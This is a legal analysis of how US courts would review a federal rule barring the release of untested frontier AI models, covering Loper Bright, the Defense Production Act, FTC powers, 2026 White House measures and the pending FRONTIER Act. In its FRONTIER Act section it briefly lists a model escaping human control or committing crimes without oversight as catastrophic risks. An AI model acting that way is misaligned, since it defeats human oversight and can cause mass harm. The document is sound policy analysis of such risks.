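# Judicial Review and the Proof US Agencies Need to Regulate Frontier AI

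## How US courts review what agencies do

In judicial review of agency action, a federal court checks whether a US government agency acted lawfully. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write rules that bind the public, grant and refuse licenses, and bring cases against those who break the rules. A person or company harmed by such a decision can usually ask a federal court to set it aside. The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal government. The APA sets procedures that agencies must follow and grounds on which courts may overturn their decisions, according to *After Chevron*, a law-firm memorandum by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and colleagues.

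The same law would govern a federal rule on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Suppose an agency issues a rule that bars developers from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until outside tests show that it meets specified safety criteria. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into the model. We will call this hypothetical rule "the example rule."

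### Where an agency's power comes from

Agencies have only the power Congress gives them, so every rule must rest on a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers it. Some statutes let an agency define a particular term. Others give it considerable discretion by letting it regulate where it finds that "appropriate" or "reasonable".

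A presidential order can direct how an agency uses its statutory powers, but it cannot add to them. The President's control over agencies has nevertheless grown. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The ruling affects who decides whether to regulate AI, but it does not change what an agency must show when it regulates.

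The APA covers nearly all executive agencies, including the independent commissions, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not cover the President. A developer could therefore use the APA to challenge an agency's rule carrying out a presidential order on AI, but not the order itself.

### Notice and comment

Agencies make most binding rules by notice and comment. A more formal procedure with a trial-like hearing also exists, but Garvey (2017), in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, describes it as rarely used. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* gives the text of section 553, which contains the ordinary steps:

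1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or the subjects it will cover.
2. Anyone interested may send in written data, views or arguments.
3. The agency considers what it has received and publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.
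4. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

Courts have interpreted these steps to require more than the text suggests. The final rule must be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so that nobody is surprised by it. An agency that proposed a duty to publish test results could not simply ban release instead. The agency must also answer significant comments. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, defines these as comments that raise relevant points and would, if adopted, require a change in the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air-pollution rule because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one such concern. But judges may not impose extra procedures, such as an additional hearing, that no statute or regulation requires.

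The work can be enormous. In Caputo's example, changing a single number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a preamble of about 200 pages.

Section 553 exempts some agency actions from notice and comment. These include statements of policy, interpretive rules (which explain the law without adding new duties), matters involving military or foreign affairs functions, and the government's own grants and contracts. An agency can also skip notice and comment for "good cause" if the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but courts check that claim. Calling the example rule "guidance" would not exempt it, because it forbids private companies to do something, and courts require the full procedure when they find that a guidance document is really a binding rule.

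Agencies must also send covered rules to Congress. Lawmakers can then use a fast-track procedure to pass a resolution disapproving them (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Who can sue, where and when

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that is traceable to the agency's action and that a favorable ruling would probably redress. A developer with a finished model above the threshold would have little difficulty showing this, since the rule keeps its product off the market. A member of the public who merely thinks the rule is unwise would lack standing, and an advocacy group that thinks the rule is too weak but has suffered no particular harm from it often would too.

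The action must also be final, meaning that it marks the end of the agency's decision process and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A published rule meets that test, while a press release or a recommendation to the President generally does not. A developer does not have to break the rule before suing, because the Supreme Court has long allowed suits before enforcement where a company must either change its conduct or risk serious penalties.

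The court that hears a challenge to a rule depends on the statute behind the rule. Under section 703 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, a challenger uses any special review procedure that Congress has created for the subject, and some of these procedures start cases in a court of appeals. If there is no such procedure, the case normally starts in a federal district court. If the agency later takes a company to court for violating the rule, the company can often also argue in its defense that the rule is illegal.

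Deadlines for suing vary just as much. Some statutes allow 60 days, but the default is six years, and since *Corner Post* (2024) that period runs from the plaintiff's injury, even if the agency finished the rule long before. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), a law firm's client alert, describes how the case allowed a truck stop that opened in 2018 to challenge debit-card rules from 2011. If the default deadline applied to the example rule, an AI company founded ten years after the rule could still challenge it.

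A winning challenger gets no money damages under the APA. The usual prize is vacatur, a court order that sets the rule aside.

### The grounds for setting a rule aside

Section 706 gives six grounds on which a court must set agency action aside:

- The action is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise contrary to law.
- It violates a constitutional right.
- It goes beyond the power that Congress gave.
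- The agency skipped a procedure that the law requires.
- The findings lack substantial evidence. The APA confines this ground to formal hearings on a record, though Congress has written the same test into some other statutes.
- The facts do not warrant the action, in the rare cases where a court tries the facts afresh.

A harmless slip is not enough, because courts must also take account of whether the error did any damage.

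Behind these grounds lie three kinds of question, and the judge's attitude changes with each.

Judges decide for themselves **what the statute means**. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges can still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is careful and has stayed the same over the years, but they don't have to follow it. If the agency based the example rule on a statute about dangerous "products", the judge would decide whether an AI model is a product.

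Judges require much less of an agency on questions of fact, such as how likely it is that a model above the threshold could help someone build a weapon, or whether outside testers can detect that ability before release. Under the substantial-evidence test, the agency's finding stands if a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate. Courts usually review findings behind ordinary notice-and-comment rules under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard instead, but the Congressional Research Service considers the difference in the amount of evidence required to be nominal.

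An agency worried about dangerous models might bar their release, require developers to publish test results, or demand better security, but a court may not choose among these options. It asks whether the agency considered the important issues and gave reasons that fit the evidence, a test most associated with *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety. The Supreme Court used even more lenient language in *Seven County* (2025). Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* quotes the justices' instruction that courts not "micromanage" agency choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness". *Seven County* concerned how thoroughly an agency must study a project's environmental effects, so it is weaker authority for upholding a rule that keeps products off the market.

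*Loper Bright* ended only part of the courts' deference to agencies, though it is sometimes read as ending all of it. The justices accepted that the APA "does mandate that judicial review of agency policymaking and factfinding be deferential", in a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era*. In practice, according to Bamberger and colleagues, challengers generally do better against an agency's legal conclusions than against its factual findings or policy choices.

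Lawyers therefore fight over whether a question is one of law, fact or policy. If a statute allows rules against "unreasonable risk", the meaning of those words is a question of law. Whether untested models pose such a risk is largely a question of fact, and how strict the tests should be is a question of policy. When Congress has used a loose term, the judge decides the outer limits of what the term permits, then reviews the agency's choice within those limits only for reasonableness. A developer will try to get its objection treated as a dispute about the limits.

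### The agency's burden and the court's check

How sure an agency must be before it acts is a separate question from the standard of review, which is how closely a court checks the agency afterward. The agency's burden of proof depends largely on the statute it is using, because Congress can require a particular finding before a rule is lawful. The APA puts the burden on whoever proposes the rule in a formal hearing, but it sets no general threshold for notice-and-comment rules.

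Some invented numbers show how the two work together. Suppose the statute requires the agency to find it more likely than not that untested models pose a serious danger. The head of the agency puts the chance at 60%, but the judge, reading the same studies, would have said 40%. The judge would still uphold the rule on this point, provided a reasonable person could have reached the agency's view. If the agency head had instead arrived at 40% and declined to regulate, the court might have upheld that decision too.

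Suppose the agency head puts the chance at only 10% but issues the rule anyway as a precaution. Even a court that defers to the agency's view of the facts would strike the rule down, because the agency has not made the finding that Congress required.

A challenger must normally show that the agency's rule is unlawful, and judges start by presuming that officials did their work properly. But a developer can win without proving that its model is safe, by pointing to a serious objection that the agency ignored or a conclusion that the agency's own evidence contradicts. The presumption does not help the agency on questions about what the statute means.

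### The record and the reasons

Courts judge a rule on the administrative record, the material the agency had before it when it decided. Section 706 refers to the "whole record", so the agency cannot rely on studies that support the rule and leave out those that don't. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the record can include any evidence the agency had at the time, whether or not a witness presented it at a hearing. With narrow exceptions, neither side can add to the record later. If a model causes a disaster a month after the agency issues the example rule, the agency cannot use it as evidence for the rule in court.

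Under the *Chenery* principle, named after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s, a court may also uphold an agency's judgment only on the grounds that the agency itself gave. Government lawyers cannot substitute a better argument during the lawsuit, and neither can judges. If the agency chose a threshold of 10^26 operations because that number seemed administratively convenient, its lawyers may not defend it in court by arguing that dangerous abilities tend to appear at that scale. Courts will, however, accept an explanation of "less than ideal clarity" if they can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

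An agency that loses on this ground can often gather evidence, explain its decision properly and issue the same rule again, though this takes more time.

### What a court would ask of the example rule

A court reviewing the example rule would ask roughly the following questions. Judges do not always follow this order, and they need not answer every question if one settles the case.

1. Can this plaintiff sue, in this court, at this time?
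2. On the best reading of the statute, did Congress give the agency power over the release of AI models?
3. Is the power so significant, economically and politically, that the agency needs clear authorization from Congress?
4. Does the evidence support the agency's finding that untested models above the threshold are dangerous enough to regulate?
5. Did the agency follow the required procedure, answer the significant comments and explain why it chose this threshold and these tests?
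6. If the statute requires the agency to weigh costs against benefits, did it do so?
7. Does the rule violate the Constitution?

Better evidence would help the agency most on questions 4 to 6. It would help little on question 2, because an agency without statutory power loses even if it has perfect proof of danger.

Questions of evidence are unusually hard for AI. The worst harms people fear from frontier models have not happened, so an agency cannot count past victims as it might with a defective car. It would have to argue from laboratory tests, smaller incidents and expert judgment. Courts sometimes give extra deference to such scientific and technical predictions, but the agency must still show how it got from this evidence to its prediction.

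The evidence also goes out of date within months. A rulemaking as long as the one on fine particles would span several generations of models. The systems the agency had tested might be obsolete by the time it published its final rule, and a developer could fairly comment that newer models or safeguards behave differently. The agency would have to answer that comment or test again.

The companies the agency wants to regulate hold much of the best evidence. Developers know how their unreleased models performed in internal tests and which safeguards failed. Section 553 lets them submit this data but does not require them to, and a company that opposes the rule has an obvious reason to be selective. Unless some other law lets the agency demand the results, it may have to defend its rule on a record that lacks them.

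## Finding a statute that gives power over frontier models

Before a court looks at any evidence about dangerous models, it has to determine which law allows the example rule. For forty years courts gave great weight to the agency's own reading of the law, but since 2024 judges have decided the question by their own reading.

### *Chevron* and its end

*Chevron* (1984) concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. In areas with dirty air, a company needed a permit to build or alter a major source of pollution. The EPA decided that a whole factory could count as one source, so a company could add a polluting boiler without a permit if it made up for the emissions elsewhere on the site. An environmental group argued that each boiler was a source of its own. The Supreme Court sided with the EPA and gave judges a two-step method for such disputes:

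1. The judge asked whether Congress had directly answered the precise question. If so, that answer controlled.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible, and had to accept a permissible reading even if another seemed better.

The theory was that Congress, by leaving a gap, had meant the agency to fill it.

*Loper Bright* was a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal fisheries law lets the government put observers on fishing boats to collect data. Congress had required certain groups of boats to pay for their observers, but the law didn't say whether Atlantic herring boats had to. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service required some of them to pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule under *Chevron* because it found the statute ambiguous and the agency's reading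 reasonable.

The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in June 2024, with six justices in the majority. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". That section requires deferential review of an agency's findings and policy choices, but not of its reading of statutes. Roberts also rejected the theory behind *Chevron*, reasoning that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and that an ambiguity does not by itself show that Congress wanted the agency to choose. Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions remain good law.

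The justices did not decide whether the herring rule was lawful. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island reheard the companion case and upheld the rule without deferring to the agency, which shows that an agency can still win after losing *Chevron*.

An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court. In *Loper Bright*, the Court kept the approach of *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which the weight of an agency's view depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. The Court added that the view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. If a statute covered models "capable of" designing a pathogen, a judge could learn a lot from an agency that had spent years measuring that ability. If an agency had called models services for a decade, and called them products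 only once it wanted to regulate them, a judge would give its view little weight.

### When Congress hands over the choice

The best reading of a statute may be that Congress left a choice to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can do this by telling the agency to define a term, to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or to act within a flexible standard such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then enforces the outer limits of that choice.

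Overtime law shows how the limits on an agency's power to define a statute's terms can decide whether a rule survives. Congress exempted executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay and told the Secretary of Labor to define those categories by regulation. The department has long defined them partly by salary, so workers paid below a set amount cannot be exempt. In September 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld a 2019 rule that set the minimum at $684 a week, because the power to define the terms included the power to use salary as a test. Two months later a federal judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that would have raised the minimum to $1,128. The judge found that a salary test set that high largely replaced the test Congress had chosen, which was the work the employee did.

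An agency defining "frontier model" under a similar clause would face the same kind of limit. It could probably base the definition on either computation or measured capabilities, but it could not include an ordinary spreadsheet program, however strong its evidence that spreadsheets cause harm.

Without an express delegation, courts have sometimes let agencies regulate new technology under existing statutes and sometimes not. In January 2025 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It held that broadband was an "information service", which the commission could not regulate in that way. Under *Chevron*, courts had upheld the commission both when it imposed such rules and when it removed them. But in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme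 Court held 7–2 that a 1968 gun law covers at least some kits of parts for building a gun at home. An old statute keeps its original meaning but can apply to things nobody had imagined when Congress passed it.

### Justice Kagan's questions about AI

At the oral argument in January 2024, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example to defend *Chevron*. She asked the fishermen's lawyer to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law. The law would inevitably have gaps, she argued, because Congress could hardly foresee what AI would look like in a week, let alone in ten years. She asked whether Congress would want those gaps filled by judges or by people who knew about AI. The lawyers opposing *Chevron* accepted that Congress could give an agency discretion, but argued that courts should not infer that it had done so from every ambiguity in a statute.

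Kagan returned to the point in her dissent, listing "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" among the matters that the majority was handing to judges. On this view, the ruling seriously damages AI regulation. Congress legislates rarely and can't amend statutes as fast as the technology changes. Judges without technical training will have to settle questions that engineers dispute, and courts in different parts of the country may settle them differently. An agency that must wait years to learn what its statute means may also regulate more timidly.

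The opposing view is that the effect is modest, since no agency was relying on *Chevron* to regulate frontier models. There was no AI statute with ambiguities that an agency could use. Old laws about chemicals or consumer goods would have been difficult to stretch to frontier models even under *Chevron*, because a judge could have found the law clear at step one and not deferred to the agency. The ruling also left in place deference to an agency's technical findings.

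The modest view seems right about the laws that existed in 2024. Kagan's worry applies more strongly to the law she was asking about, which Congress had yet to write. How strongly depends on the drafting, because Congress can now avoid much of the problem by expressly delegating authority.

*Loper Bright* also makes it harder for a new administration to reverse course. Under *Chevron*, an agency could switch to the opposite reading of an ambiguous statute when a new President took office. If a court now holds that an AI model is a "product", later officials who dislike regulation cannot read the word differently.

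Agencies also gain no special authority when they use an old statute to block regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* argues that the commission's power to override state law is limited. A court would weigh an FTC policy statement on that question under *Skidmore*, then decide for itself.

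### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 executive order

The federal government's main attempt to regulate frontier models under an existing law relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could get what the military needed from private industry. It lets the President require companies to fill defense orders before other orders, allocate materials, services and facilities, and pay companies to expand production. Recent Presidents have also used it to speed up supplies of vaccines and infant formula. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an agency must check that the power it needs is still in force.

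In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. One part told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models against theft, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

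The order needed statutory authority to create these duties. It cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, and the Commerce Department relied on section 705 to implement the order. That section lets the President demand reports and records that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to carry out the Act. Congress had specified that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support national defense.

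The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, less than three months after *Loper Bright*. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell the bureau if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or acquire a cluster above a set size, within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau reasoned that defense manufacturers would build these models into military equipment, so the government needed to know what industry could produce and whether it was secure and reliable.

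Critics argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies, not to protect the public from a product, and that whether a chatbot can help build a weapon is not a question about supply. The bureau had surveyed industries under section 705 for decades, but usually to learn about capacity and suppliers. Regular reports that were triggered by a company's plans and included safety-test results looked more like the start of a regulatory system.

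The objection has some force against the reporting rule, though probably not enough to defeat all of it. "Necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" is the kind of language that *Loper Bright* treats as a delegation. A military that depends on AI has good reason to ask whether a supplier's model behaves reliably or whether a foreign government could steal it. The demand for red-team results unrelated to any defense use would have been harder to justify. No court decided the question. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule.

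The same objection is close to decisive against the example rule. Section 705 is a power to collect information, so it would not support a ban on release. The agency would have to rely instead on the power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Allocation normally means directing something scarce to those who need it most. Congress also prohibited using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the President finds, among other things, that the material is scarce and essential to national defense. A finished model is not scarce, since its developer can copy it at almost no cost. The example rule would also withhold an untested model from everyone, including the Pentagon's suppliers, which seems at odds with the goal of securing supplies.

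The Defense Production Act might help an agency get the test results it needs for its record, but the Act probably does not authorize the restriction those results would justify. The Act also exempts some actions from ordinary APA procedure, which would speed up collecting the information.

### Consumer protection, product safety and chemicals

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices in almost every industry. Tech Policy Press describes deception as a misrepresentation, omission or other practice that misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably. The FTC could easily bring a deception case against a developer that advertised outside safety tests it had never commissioned, but not against one that released a dangerous model and told the truth about it.

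To act against that developer, the FTC would need its unfairness power. Congress has limited this power to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Consumers must not be able to reasonably avoid the injury, and it must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition. Because likely injury is enough, the commission can act before anyone is hurt. But someone harmed by a terrorist who used the model may never have been the developer's customer, and the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the injury. To issue a general rule on unfair practices, the commission must also have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, which is difficult when the feared event has never happened.

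The FTC has recently read section 5 narrowly for AI. In 2024 it imposed a consent order, a settlement with binding terms, on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate false product reviews. In December 2025 its only two commissioners, both Republicans, voted to set the order aside. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), they concluded that Rytr had not violated section 5 and that the potential misuse of an AI tool was not enough to establish a violation. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* concludes that a section 5 case needs facts showing actual unfair or deceptive practices, not just hypothetical misuse by customers.

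That decision does not bind the courts. A future commission could argue that releasing an untested model is unfair, and a judge would have to find the best reading of the statute. But because the commission would have changed its position, the judge would have less reason to give its reading weight under *Skidmore*.

The Consumer Product Safety Act seems closer to the subject. It lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission set safety standards for consumer products and ban a product that poses an unreasonable risk of injury if no feasible standard would protect the public. The Act defines a consumer product as an "article" made or distributed for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or otherwise. A household robot is clearly an article, but it is much harder to apply that word to a model that runs in a distant data center and that customers reach through a website. *VanDerStok*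 shows that the Supreme Court can read a noun in an old statute broadly, but that case involved physical parts that could become a gun in minutes. Even if a court agreed that a model is an article, the Act would not cover models sold only to businesses, which may be just as capable.

The Toxic Substances Control Act has almost the right structure. A manufacturer must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and the EPA must assess the risk before production can begin. Applied to models instead of chemicals, this process would resemble the example rule. But Congress defined a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", which a model does not have. The EPA therefore could not regulate a model under the Act, though it could regulate a toxic compound that the model had designed.

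The Food and Drug Administration reviews some AI software as a medical device, because Congress's definition of a device depends on whether the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. That definition gives the agency no power over a general-purpose model that its developer does not market for medicine.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has some of the most relevant expertise but almost no power to compel anyone. Congress directed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It can write test methods and evaluate models that developers choose to share. Developers can ignore its advice unless another law or a contract makes it binding. NIST could help design the tests in the example rule, but another agency would have to require them.

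Suppose laboratory work proved that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. That evidence might help the FTC show that injury was likely, but the model would still not be a chemical substance, and NIST would still have no power to forbid its release.

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly lets an agency license frontier models or keep untested ones off the market. Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

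On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law-firm analysis, calls it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The order requires agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the government can examine a model's national security risks for up to a month, but only if the developer agrees to take part. The opinion site American Courant quotes the order's statement that nothing in it creates "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but argues that "voluntary" understates how much influence officials will gain.

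The order gives them no legal power to stop a developer that declines, whatever influence they gain in practice. In September a coalition of advocates complained that it could not read the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish the framework and develop it openly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it with the President. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

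- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The signatories set no deadlines until December 3, when they agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee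 review compliance by that date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord has little legal force of its own. Congress did not pass it, and no agency issued it as a rule. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that missed the December deadline would break a public promise, but the Accord would not let the government fine the company or keep its model off the market. According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually follow. Until they do, the Accord cannot authorize the example rule.

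A broken promise could still have legal consequences under section 5. The Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The same reasoning would apply in 2026 if a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. The argument works less well for vague promises. A company that "aims" to hold a meeting and fails has not necessarily misled anyone, and a company that writes its own minimum standards can make them easy to meet. The FTC would also have to be willing to sue. Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the commission when it dropped the Rytr order, is a vice chair of the White House task force.

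The Accord also does not solve the agency's shortage of evidence. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so an agency building a record for the example rule would still need the company's consent, or a separate legal power, to see the auditors' findings.

### What the pending bills would change

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). They include the American AI Security Act of September 18, which contains mandatory requirements, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The White House has also proposed legislation, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (AGORA, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current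 Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) best shows how an AI statute might fare under *Loper Bright*. Representative Jay Obernolte (R-CA) introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four other members. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists its referral to two House committees.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the example rule. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make rules by notice and comment. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework that meets the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, and pay for annual audits. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification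 organization" to judge whether they control catastrophic risk adequately.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers help with weapons beyond what is publicly available, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control.

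If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The Secretary would have to show at an expedited hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A federal court in Washington could then set aside a final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

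Even this bill would probably not authorize the example rule. The Under Secretary might argue that "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks include passing outside tests before release. But under the bill, a framework must describe how the developer decides whether to deploy a model, which leaves the decision with the developer. The bill covers forced suspension separately, one developer at a time, and requires a specific finding. A judge looking for the best reading would likely conclude that Congress had not put a general licensing power in the rules about paperwork. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports that conclusion by calling the rulemaking authority "narrow".

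The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use another law for this purpose unless it expressly referred to that procedure, so an agency could no longer try to use the Defense Production Act.

Some of its gaps are the kind Kagan had in mind. Developers often train a model on text that another model has generated. The definition includes the original training run and later fine-tuning but does not mention generated data, so it is unclear whether the computation used to produce that text counts toward 10^26. Under *Chevron*, the Under Secretary could have chosen any reasonable answer. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide, and a developer would have a decent argument that the computation does not count, because the drafters evidently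 knew how to address such links when they wanted to. The section on emergency orders expressly covers models trained on a restricted model's outputs.

The Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level "best calculated" to capture the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Because the bill expressly delegates this decision, a court would give the Under Secretary room in choosing a number. But the bill permits only increases, and better algorithms tend to let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, no matter how convincing the evidence.

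The July 22 text also contains a drafting mistake. Several provisions cite lettered subsections of the definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. Courts can correct obvious slips, and (l), the twelfth letter, clearly refers to the twelfth definition, but an agency should not have to begin its first lawsuit by asking a judge to correct its statute. The bill is also careless about the new office, creating the post of Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office.

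### Drafting a clause that would survive

If Congress wanted to authorize the example rule, it could write something like this invented clause:

> The Secretary shall by regulation prohibit the release of a frontier model until an independent evaluator determines that it meets safety criteria. The Secretary shall set the criteria at the level the Secretary considers appropriate to prevent catastrophic harm. "Frontier model" and "release" have the meanings that the Secretary gives them by regulation, taking into account the computation used in training, the model's capabilities and the burden on developers. The Secretary may raise or lower any threshold as technology changes.

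The first sentence states the power explicitly, so nobody would need to argue that a ban on release is a form of allocation or that a model is an article. The explicit wording would also help meet the Supreme Court's demand in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) for clear authorization of major policies.

The second sentence uses "appropriate", one of the flexible words that *Loper Bright* mentions. A developer could still argue that the Secretary's criteria were unreasonable, but could not win merely by persuading the judge that other criteria would be better.

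The third sentence, like the clause in overtime law, lets the Secretary decide whether computation spent on generated data counts, or whether giving a model to 50 selected customers is a "release". The listed factors give the judge a way to identify the outer limits of that discretion. They also help satisfy the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its discretion. The Supreme Court applied that rule leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. But a clause that allowed the Secretary to regulate "any software as the public interest requires" would be riskier. Congress should therefore define "catastrophic harm" itself, perhaps with figures like those in the FRONTIER Act.

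With the power to lower thresholds, the Secretary could adjust them in either direction as the evidence changes. Congress could also specify what finding it wants the Secretary to make and what evidence is sufficient. It might state that the Secretary may rely on laboratory tests and need not wait for an actual injury. Otherwise, developers and the agency would dispute how much proof the statute requires, and a judge would decide that too.

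Congress could go further and tell courts to accept the Secretary's reasonable reading of the whole statute, which would restore *Chevron* for this one subject. The majority in *Loper Bright* relied on the APA, and Congress can make exceptions to that law. But Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, wrote separately that *Chevron* deference also violated the Constitution's separation of powers, so developers would challenge a clause that revived it. Delegating specific choices to the Secretary is safer because the Court has described that method as legitimate.

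## Checking whether the rule raises a major question

Even if the words of a statute could cover frontier models, the agency may lose under the major questions doctrine. The judge first asks whether the agency is claiming a power of vast economic and political significance. If it is, the agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of the statute.

The major questions doctrine concerns an agency's power, so evidence of danger cannot make up for missing authorization. It matters only if an ordinary reading of the statute covers the rule. Otherwise the agency has already lost, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted in his dissent in the Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The example rule would probably fail under the chemicals law before a judge reached the doctrine. The doctrine is a bigger threat where the statute's text more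 plausibly covers the rule, as with the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair" practices.

### From cigarettes to student loans

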